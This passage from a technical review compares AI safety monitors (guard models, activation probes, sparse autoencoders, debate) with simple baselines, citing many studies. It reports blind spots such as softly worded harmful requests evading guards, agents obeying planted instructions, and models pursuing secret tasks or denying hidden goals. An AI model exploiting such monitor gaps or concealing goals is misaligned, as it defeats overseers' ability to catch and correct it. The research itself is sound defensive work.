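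Loosening the thresholds to flag 10% of harmless prompts narrowed the gap, but the four guards still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average, and let through more than a third of the 344.

### Stacking monitors

Developers often run several monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting a request as flagged if either monitor in the pair flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

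But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, because each monitor added its own false alarms. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it alone flagged 1.8%, it let through 116. The second monitor therefore prevented only eight more of the 344 than loosening the threshold did.

Holding a pair to a total of 1% requires a stricter threshold for each monitor. Under that limit, when a flag from either monitor was enough, no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair let through 163 requests, and all seven monitors together let through 184. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did better when their scores were averaged, letting through 133 requests. No other pair beat the best single monitor with averaging.

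Karne attributes the failure to shared blind spots. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict, but this overlap explains only a small part of the result. If the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the 344 requests had been unrelated, the pair would still have let through 149 at the stricter thresholds, hardly fewer than the 153 that one monitor let through. The larger problem is that every monitor detects softly worded requests poorly, and does worse when its threshold has to rise to offset another monitor's false alarms.

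### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

Karne then tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of data. He split the 647 requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing. After each run, he reset the guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The protected model answered the indirect version of 105 of the test requests.

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with violent words flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
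|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | .24 | 0.6% | 0.4% | .44 |
| Harmful requests, original wording | .42 | 0.2% | 13.7% | .46 |
| Harmful requests, all three wordings | .98 | 16.1% | 11.2% | .64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three wordings | .89 | 1.1% | 9.4% | .55 |
| As above, with extra harmless data and a penalty | .88 | 1.1% | 4.8% | .52 |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly closed the gap, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests that used indirect phrasing. Only the harmful training examples had used indirect phrasing, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings removed most of these false positives and left recall at .89, up from .24 for the original guard.

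The remaining problem is false alarms on harmless requests that contain violent-sounding words. The original guard flagged about one of 250 such requests, and the retrained guard flagged about 23. For the last row of the table, Karne added harmless requests with such words to the training data and penalized the guard for moving away from its original verdicts on harmless text. This roughly halved the false alarms but lowered recall on requests that use persuasion techniques by 13 points.

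A more obvious remedy, training the guard on "hard negatives", lowered recall. These are safe requests that look like harmful ones, and developers often train guards on them. When Karne added 1,350 of them to the mixture that had reached .89, average recall on the other test sets fell from .55 back to .44, the original guard's level. When he added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered requests fell to .04.

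A simpler alternative to retraining is to lower the original guard's threshold. At a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary harmless prompts, the original guard catches 68% of the answered requests, well short of what the retrained guard catches when flagging only 1%. That makes a strong case for retraining. However, the same model, following the same instructions, rewrote both the training and test requests, so the retrained guard may partly have learned that model's style. The 11-point gain on the 24 other test sets is probably a better guide than the 65-point gain here to what a developer could expect on unfamiliar requests.

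### Probes that repeat the model's decision

The model's own refusals are a particularly difficult baseline for probes, because the activations that probes use also determine whether the model refuses. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 probes and similar monitors with the refusals of 15 models on reworded harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they set a monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

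With that threshold, wins and losses on harmless prompts cancel out, so the whole difference comes from disagreements about harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues write the gain in recall as

gain = (1 − *p*) × *h*ₐ − *p* × (1 − *h*ᵣ)

where *p* is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, *h*ₐ is the monitor's recall on those it answers, and *h*ᵣ is its recall on those it refuses. The first term is the share of harmful prompts that are wins, and the second is the share that are losses. This makes the comparison a disagreement test in all but name, with the source datasets' labels deciding who was right.

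The result depended on where in the prompt the monitor took its activations. At the last word of the user's request, the original Latent Guard did worse than the model's own refusals. In every model tested, it also ranked prompts by harm less accurately than a word-count classifier did. Linear probes at that position did about as well as a text classifier trained on the same examples, so access to the activations gave no clear advantage.

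Activations from just before the model begins its reply were more useful. Monitors using them caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's refusals caught 32%. By the formula, a monitor that gains 12 points must catch at least 18% of the harmful prompts that the model answered, and more if it missed any that the model refused.

But some of those wins were false, because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A reply that refused in other words counted as an answer, so when the monitor flagged the prompt, the flag counted as a catch even though the model had already refused. Like a biased adjudicator, this error turns agreements into wins for the costlier mechanism.

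To find out whether a monitor responds to the prompt's harmfulness or to the model's own decision, they used disagreements between models. Take the prompts that model A refused and model B answered, or the reverse. Let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt A refused than to one A answered, and define π_BA in the same way for B. The statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

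Π is 0 if the two monitors rank the prompts identically, because whatever makes one look right then makes the other look wrong. It is positive if each monitor follows its own model's decision. The probability that a model's reply begins with typical words of refusal is about as direct a measure of that decision as one can get, and it gives a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

In this and related tests, activations at the end of the request were largely independent of the model's decision, while those just before the reply followed it closely. Across the 38 monitors, those that improved most over the refusals were also most closely tied to them. Such a monitor can catch requests that the model nearly refused, but it is a poor backup for requests that the model is entirely willing to answer, where a developer most needs a monitor.

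### Compliance detectors that ignore the rule

Some detectors check text against a specific rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rule makes any difference, using the same detector without the rule, or with the wrong one, as the baseline.

Most of the tests used their own simple probe. It averages the activations for about ten compliant and ten violating texts separately, then subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. A new text's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction. The main test data cover 20 regulatory areas, and each case consists of a rule and a description of what somebody did.

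| Input to the probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule only | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule didn't significantly lower the AUC in any of the 20 areas. On two other models, from the Qwen family, it did so in two areas, but only slightly.

An unchanged AUC could hide many changed verdicts that cancel out, so a case-by-case test is more convincing. Sadhu and colleagues ran one on Latent Policy Guard, a guard model that takes written rules as input. They took 182 cases that it had flagged as violations and replaced the relevant rule with one that allowed the conduct, so the correct verdict changed every time. The guard changed its verdict in 7.1% of cases, or about 13, even though it had identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive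 the rule, so their failure to use it shows only that they weren't built for this task.

To test whether a detector does better when the data forces it to use the rule, the researchers built 200 sets of four cases, with each set combining two rules with two scenarios. In one set, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the alternative rule swaps the limits. A dormant institutional account with $2,500 qualifies only under the first rule, and a personal one only under the second, so the detector needs both the rule and the scenario to find the answer.

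On these cases the guards and the existing probes had AUCs between about 0.50 and 0.54. The best probe trained on the new data got all four cases right in 11% of sets, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A general language model that had to answer immediately also did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.507. When the same model could reason in writing first, its AUC rose to 0.849. This is strong evidence that the extra computation helped, although it comes from one prompt, one run and only 40 of the 200 sets.

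### Word counts as the baseline

Sadhu and colleagues also compared their probe with trivial baselines that nobody would regard as compliance detectors. Their preregistered criterion required the probe to beat the best of these baselines in at least 12 of the 20 areas, with a confidence interval that excluded zero after correction for multiple tests, but the probe did so in only 11.

The strongest baseline was a measure of positive or negative sentiment fitted to film reviews, which had an average AUC of 0.914. A word-count classifier reached 0.896. Taking the best baseline in each area gives an average of 0.925, only 0.027 below the probe. An earlier calculation wrongly had the probe passing in 13 areas, because a filter in the program had dropped the sentiment baseline without warning and a rounding error had let one more area pass. Some of the nine failures are weak evidence about the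 probe, because the area had as few as 16 test pairs or a baseline was already close to perfect.

The researchers next tested the probe on unfamiliar data. They collected eleven datasets on compliance and safety, fitted the probe to ten of them and tested it on the eleventh, then repeated this with each dataset held out in turn. The probe's average AUC was 0.728, the same as that of a word-count classifier tested in the same way.

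Although the averages were tied, the probe was better on five datasets and word counts on six, sometimes by a wide margin. On the 20-area compliance data, the probe had an AUC of 0.783 and word counts 0.523, barely better than chance. On a set of legal questions, word counts had 0.865 and the probe 0.549. A developer choosing between them would therefore have to test both on the kind of text the product handles. Even on the compliance data, the probe's lead shrank from 0.26 to about 0.06 when both methods could learn from examples of that data.

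These comparisons use overall scores rather than disagreements, so they don't show which cases each method got right. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) come a little closer to a disagreement test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, because they also report how far errors overlap. They compared classifiers based on word and character counts, which run on ordinary processors, with small neural guards that need graphics processors. The cheapest transformer-based guard (transformers are the usual design for language models) cost 45 times as much per request as one of the word-count classifiers.

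On attacks from sources used in training, the best lightweight classifier came within one percentage point of the best transformer guard on F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On attacks with disguised spelling, the lightweight classifier's F1 was more than 26 points higher than the guard's. On attacks from five sources not used in training, every lightweight classifier's F1 was below 0.43.

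Those failures are a particular problem for a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to the neural guard. The simple classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless, so the neural guard would never have received them. Majhi and colleagues found that sending 20% of the unfamiliar inputs to the neural guard raised the whole system's F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573. On familiar attacks, the errors of a word-count classifier and a small neural guard overlapped by just 23%, which suggests that the two could complement each other if there were a better way to detect inputs the word-count classifier is likely to get wrong.

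### What activations add to a monitor that reads the text

A team that already has a monitor that reads text needs to know how much the monitor improves when it also gets the activations. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured this for deception probes in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), where "black" monitors lack access to the model's internals and "white" monitors have it. Gao made the same kind of comparison on four tasks in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), with false alarms limited to 5% and 10%.

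| Task | Recall at 5%, text only | Recall at 5%, with activations | Recall at 10%, text only | Recall at 10%, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise high-stakes requests | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Predict whether a model will refuse | 61% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Predict whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 22 of 38 |
| Predict whether a browser agent will fail | no valid threshold | no valid threshold | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

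This measures an add-on directly, on the same cases, although Gao reports the net change in recall, not separate wins and losses. The gain was clearest for high-stakes requests, at 26 points (95% interval 15 to 43), but the text-only monitor in that task used only simple features of the words. For predicting refusals, the text-only monitor also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and the gain was 11 points. The 10% limit left less room for improvement, and at that limit the interval for high-stakes requests includes zero.

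In the third task, an agent handled requests after somebody had planted a malicious instruction in its data. At the 10% limit, the monitors with and without activations made identical decisions on all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction, so adding activations caught no more of them. A different version of the probe had an AUC of 0.92 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but caught none of the 38 at the 5% limit. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases, and treats the sample as too small for a firm conclusion.

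The fourth task had too few harmless cases to set a usable threshold. As with an audit that finds no failures, a tester needs at least 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of harmless cases in general. Even a 10% limit requires 29. Gao had 23, so the monitor had no usable threshold and raised no alarms. A careless writer could have reported that as a false positive rate of zero.

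Gao also points out that a model calculates its activations from its input, so an ideal reader with the same input and unlimited computing power could predict at least as well as any probe. When activations improve a monitor, this shows that the monitor's text reader was limited, not that the activations contained information missing from the input. That improvement may still be enough reason for a developer to use a probe, since a probe needs much less computing power than a better reader. But the developer should also compare the probe with a better reader.

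The gain from using activations also depends on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) studied wrong answers instead of harmful ones, and found that activations raised AUC by 0.0016 to 0.0596 over a baseline that used only the model's output. The smallest gains came on the task where the baseline was already close to perfect.

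#### When the probe is the cheaper mechanism

A probe that costs far less to run than a text-reading monitor can replace it if it does as well alone, even if it would add nothing to the monitor. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of replacement on AI agents with secret instructions to pursue a second task. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question asking whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for, then compared the probe's scores when the inserted answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

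On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, and the best text-reading monitor 97.7%. On another, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These differences are small, but the gap was large at a 1% false positive rate. Of the steps that the biggest Qwen model took after starting the secret task, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. If the result holds up, developers should drop the text-reading monitor, which is the costlier of the two.

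The comparison has limitations. Hollinsworth and colleagues hid the agent's written reasoning from the text-reading monitors because they expect future models' reasoning to be less informative. A company that can read that reasoning today has a stronger baseline than the one they tested. Commercial monitors refused to process many of the transcripts, which lowered their scores. The researchers also set the 1% thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for testing, and compared the best of four probe designs for each agent. They report each monitor's recall but not how often one caught steps the other missed, so the text-reading monitor might still be worth keeping as an add-on.

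In another experiment, they tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. Probes read the activations, which are affected by the differences in the models' weights. On five of the eight models, the probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUC between 90.4% and 99.7%. But a baseline that takes very little compute did about as well. For this baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. Across the eight models, the median AUC was 91.3% for the baseline and 90.8% for one of the best probe designs.

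## Sparse autoencoders against simple probes and prompts

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the thing it detects, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. An SAE is a second neural network that represents the original model's activations using a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped that these features would correspond to concepts people recognise, such as violence or a living room, so that a developer could build a detector for harmful requests from a few of them.

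An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activations *x* for one token into a much longer list *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*z* = *f*( *W*ₑ *x* + *b*ₑ )  and  *x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

The numbers in *z* are called latents. Gemma-2-9B, the Google model used in most of the tests below, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, and its SAEs have between 16,000 and a million latents. The function *f* sets nearly all of them to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping few latents active. Researchers then collect the texts on which a latent is most active and have a language model write a short description of the latent.

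There were two reasons to expect this to help with safety. A probe that weighs thousands of activations can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to. And if one latent stands for one concept, adding its direction to the activations should steer the model towards that concept without retraining. But the evidence was limited. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, acknowledged that many of the theorised benefits had not yet appeared, though it found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting misuse related to biology.

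### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether somebody who already has ordinary probes gains anything from SAE probes as well. They call their method the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is one way of training a probe. It works like this:

1. Collect 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page.
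2. Run every text through the model and save the activations for its last token.
3. Train five kinds of ordinary probe on the activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with ten settings of each.
4. Train the SAE probes. For each latent, take the difference between its average value on the "yes" texts and on the "no" texts, keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences, and fit a logistic regression to those.
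5. For each dataset, pick the probe with the highest AUC on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), first from the ordinary probes alone and then from all of them.
6. Compare the AUC of the two picks on test data that played no part in the choice.

The last two steps are needed because a researcher who trained many SAE probes and reported whichever did best on the test data would probably find some that beat the baseline by luck. The quiver method makes its selection before using the test data, as a practitioner would have to.

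With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was the pick on 14 of the 113 tasks. On the other 99, the practitioner ends up with the same probe whether or not SAEs are available, so the difference is exactly zero. This makes the quiver a disagreement test in which the cases are whole tasks:

average change in AUC = (14 / 113) × average change on the 14 tasks

To raise the overall average by 0.01, the SAE probes would have had to gain about 0.08 on the tasks where they were selected. The average fell slightly instead. Adding candidates can lower the average because each one is another chance for a mediocre probe to score best on the validation data by luck.

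The quiver keeps only one probe per task, so it tests SAE probes as replacements for the other probes rather than combined with them. An SAE probe that lost narrowly on all 99 tasks might still have caught cases that the winning probe missed.

### Harder conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues did not expect SAEs to help much when labelled data was plentiful, so they tested four conditions in which a probe is more likely to learn the wrong thing.

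| Condition | What they changed | How they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | Quiver |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Changed texts | Test texts translated, reworded or otherwise altered, in 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

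They dropped the quiver in the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, which made it unreliable for choosing a probe.

SAE probes were now chosen for up to 40 datasets, so they could affect the average more, but it did not improve meaningfully at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise. On changed texts, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression.

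One failure involved a latent described as "mentions of living rooms", which had an AUC of 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contain the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all, which a developer could not have known from the description.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Bricken and colleagues had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while the main quiver test used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest values on 60 datasets, but kept their ordinary probes on the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

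Testing on a subset can make a mechanism look better than it is, as a result on the grammar dataset CoLA shows. One latent repeatedly marked sentences as ungrammatical that the dataset labelled grammatical, and many of them were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels on 1,000 sentences. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate than logistic regression on those with correct labels.

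### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks and made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests about harmful text that were not in the probes' training data.

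An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To see where the loss came from, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction *x̂* instead of the original activations. This lowered AUC by at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that helps a probe mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

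The baseline had an AUC of 0.999, which left almost no errors to correct, so this test could hardly have shown SAE probes to be better. To allow for this, the team had decided that an SAE probe would also be encouraging if it came close to the baseline while working in a different way, but none came close enough.

Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was also a little unfair to the SAEs. In an early version, one of the most useful latents responded to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts included questions. The team removed this and similar clues before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the final test. An ordinary classifier might also have exposed the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing by running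 an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

DeepMind's team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that the probing result alone would not have been enough for this decision, but that other groups had reported failures at the same time and the successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour in models.

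### Steering against a written instruction

One of those failures came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote examples that did or did not involve the concept. The detection test included near misses that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers altered the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions, and a language-model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

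score = 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

and counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked better than every other method of steering, and fine-tuning came second. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the average activations of the positive examples, subtract those of the negative examples, and use the result as a direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

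The list of concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which could help the SAE method but hurts it when a description is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description read "names of researchers and scientific authors". Wu and colleagues therefore included a version of the SAE method that ignores the descriptions and picks whichever latent best separates the training examples.

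For a developer who wants to change how a chatbot behaves, steering has to beat prompting, which takes almost no extra work or compute. Steering could still be worth testing where prompts fail, for example when users try to talk the model out of its instructions. An average score over ordinary instructions doesn't measure performance in those cases.

### A case where the SAE helped

OpenAI's comparison was more favourable to sparse autoencoders. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested monitors for a version of GPT-4o on harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. The monitoring method that needs the least labelling is to show the model the text and ask, for instance, whether it contains violence. "Prompted probing" asks the same question but applies a trained probe to the model's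 activations instead of reading its answer.

Asking the model was a reasonable baseline, but probes could do substantially better when they had enough training data. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when the extra computation is available, because it needs fewer labels and works well on unfamiliar data. When computation is limited at inference, they found that probes on SAE latents outperformed probes on raw activations.

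The recommendation depends on whether a developer needs to limit the computation for each conversation or the computation for initial training. Prompted probing makes the model read every conversation again. If the question comes before the conversation, the model must reread the whole conversation for each kind of harm. If the question comes at the end, the model can reread the conversation once and then process only the short questions. With ten kinds of harm and questions a fiftieth as long as the conversation, that is equivalent to 1 + 10/50 = 1.2 readings instead of about ten. An SAE adds much less computation per conversation but must be trained first. OpenAI's SAE had 512,000 latents and was trained on activations from about 144 billion tokens. A company that monitors a lot of traffic for many kinds of harm can spread the training computation over many uses, but a small team with one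 filter probably can't.

The SAE probes in this study used each latent's highest value across the text, a step that had raised SAE probes' win rate in an earlier test by Kantamneni and colleagues. A developer who wants to rely on the advantage should check that it holds against an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, because SAE probes lost more than half of their wins in the earlier test when compared with that baseline.

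### Was this the right test?

Anthropic researcher Sam Marks argued in reply to the DeepMind post that such experiments don't test what people claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than one that uses all the activations. The experiments would then be evidence against a theory about classifiers, or against interpretability as a whole, more than against SAEs.

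Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered in the same exchange that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. His point is more relevant to a team choosing a monitor, because the linear probe catches more and takes less compute, whatever the reason for the SAE's failure. Marks's point is more useful for deciding what to research.

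Another commenter objected that the task favours linear probes by design. The experimenter starts with a human definition of harmful intent, and a linear probe fits exactly that definition. The model may use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that captured that concept accurately would score worse wherever it differs from the human definition. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse.

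Two technical choices in the quiver test may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues took activations from layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there, but SAE probes might have done better at another layer. They also used only one kind of classifier on the SAE latents, compared with five on the raw activations. However, they narrowed down the available SAEs using average results on test data, which gave the SAE probes a small advantage. They repeated their core experiments on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the improvement from newer designs was too small to distinguish from noise.

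Marks proposes a different use, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and removes those that a classifier shouldn't rely on. In one experiment, this stopped a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, and it required no examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUC on changed texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the change of texts had lowered it.

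The argument for this use is strongest where nobody can collect the right labels. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects the user to believe, and on most questions the two are the same. Researchers could train a probe to tell them apart if they could label cases where they differ, but on hard questions perhaps nobody can. A sceptic in the discussion doubted that labels would often be impossible to collect if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

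### The value of finding something unexpected

A detection score also doesn't measure whether a method can find things researchers weren't looking for. The DeepMind team hadn't set out to detect question marks, but a latent that detected them revealed a flaw in the team's data. Nanda thinks most of the interesting applications of SAEs involve this kind of discovery.

Researchers can also test discovery against a baseline. They could give two groups of auditors the same models with planted faults, provide only one group with the tool, and count the faults that each group found and the other missed. Marks reports that in one such auditing exercise, plain semantic search through the training data was a good substitute for SAEs.

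A newer tool has done better on this kind of test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction more accurate. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. They could succeed without the misaligned model's training data, which a semantic search would need. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed these findings with other methods.

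### Method minimalism and the case against it

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on DeepMind's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on safety, with test tasks to measure progress. Part of their approach is "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest method that might work, such as a prompt or a linear probe, and building something more complex only when that isn't good enough.

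This is good advice for choosing a monitor, but as a research policy it could lead people to abandon a method that needs years of development before it beats a prompt. Natural language autoencoders required training two language models jointly, but they now do something better than simpler tools did.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the pessimism about ambitious reverse-engineering. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, so a network had to be untangled before anyone could study it. Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a model with the same size and training data but ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of them are. Cammarata calls this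 view a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can aim for a full understanding of networks with a simpler tool than an SAE.

It would also add an alternative to SAEs that takes little compute, because neurons come with the model and need no training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by the text that activates them and what they add to the model's output. The neurons mostly detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. A developer without labels could therefore try neurons before training an SAE, while one with labels should probably start with a probe.

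Work on SAEs continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new SAE variant in June that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Other groups have focused on probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how its task is scored.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus from decomposing models into interpretable parts to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

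One of Lindsey's reasons is that the baseline, a monitor that reads only text, may begin to miss more because recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic observed this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A tool that added nothing to a text monitor in 2025 might add something now, but developers would have to repeat the comparison on each new model to find out.

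## Debate and panels of judges against a single judge

A team can also put more resources into judging. In a debate, two language models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. In a panel, several judges assess the same case, then vote on a verdict or discuss the case until they reach one.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not find a flaw alone might recognise it once an opponent had pointed it out. A panel could also improve on a single judge, because if the judges make different mistakes, the majority should outvote most of those mistakes.

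Both methods take several times as much work as a single judge. A debate with three turns per side needs six arguments before the judge begins. A panel of three needs three verdicts, plus any discussion among the judges.

The natural baseline for a debate is the same judge answering without the debate. A panel should have to beat its best member, because a team that can run the panel can also run that member alone. The team should pick that member using separate labelled cases. If the panel's members discuss the case or come from different companies, the team should also compare the panel with several independent samples from one model, to see whether the discussion or the variety adds anything.

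### Short debates that did not help

Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, reported an early test with people in every role. Readers answered hard multiple-choice questions about a text of roughly 5,000 words, with less than the 20 minutes or so they would need to read it. Skilled writers gave them arguments for and against each answer, with pointers to key quotes. The readers were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, although the quotes helped a little. A follow-up that added a round of counterarguments did not help either.

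People with unlimited time got about 90% of the questions right, but readers under the time limit could not reliably tell which argument was misleading. Bowman took the result as only slight evidence against debate. Christiano replied that he strongly suspected longer debates could handle these questions, and that it would be significant if they couldn't.

Later results were mixed, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate helped when the debaters could consult a source text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

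### Judgements corrected and judgements spoiled

Carro and colleagues tested debate on facts that few people know. For example, a judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Every judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

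The first choice is the baseline, so a change from wrong to right is a win for debate and a change from right to wrong is a loss. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Judge | Judgements | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 198 | 168 | 179 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 198 | 184 | 190 | 6 | 0 |
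| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 196 | 180 | 179 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 198 | 171 | 168 | 8 | 11 |
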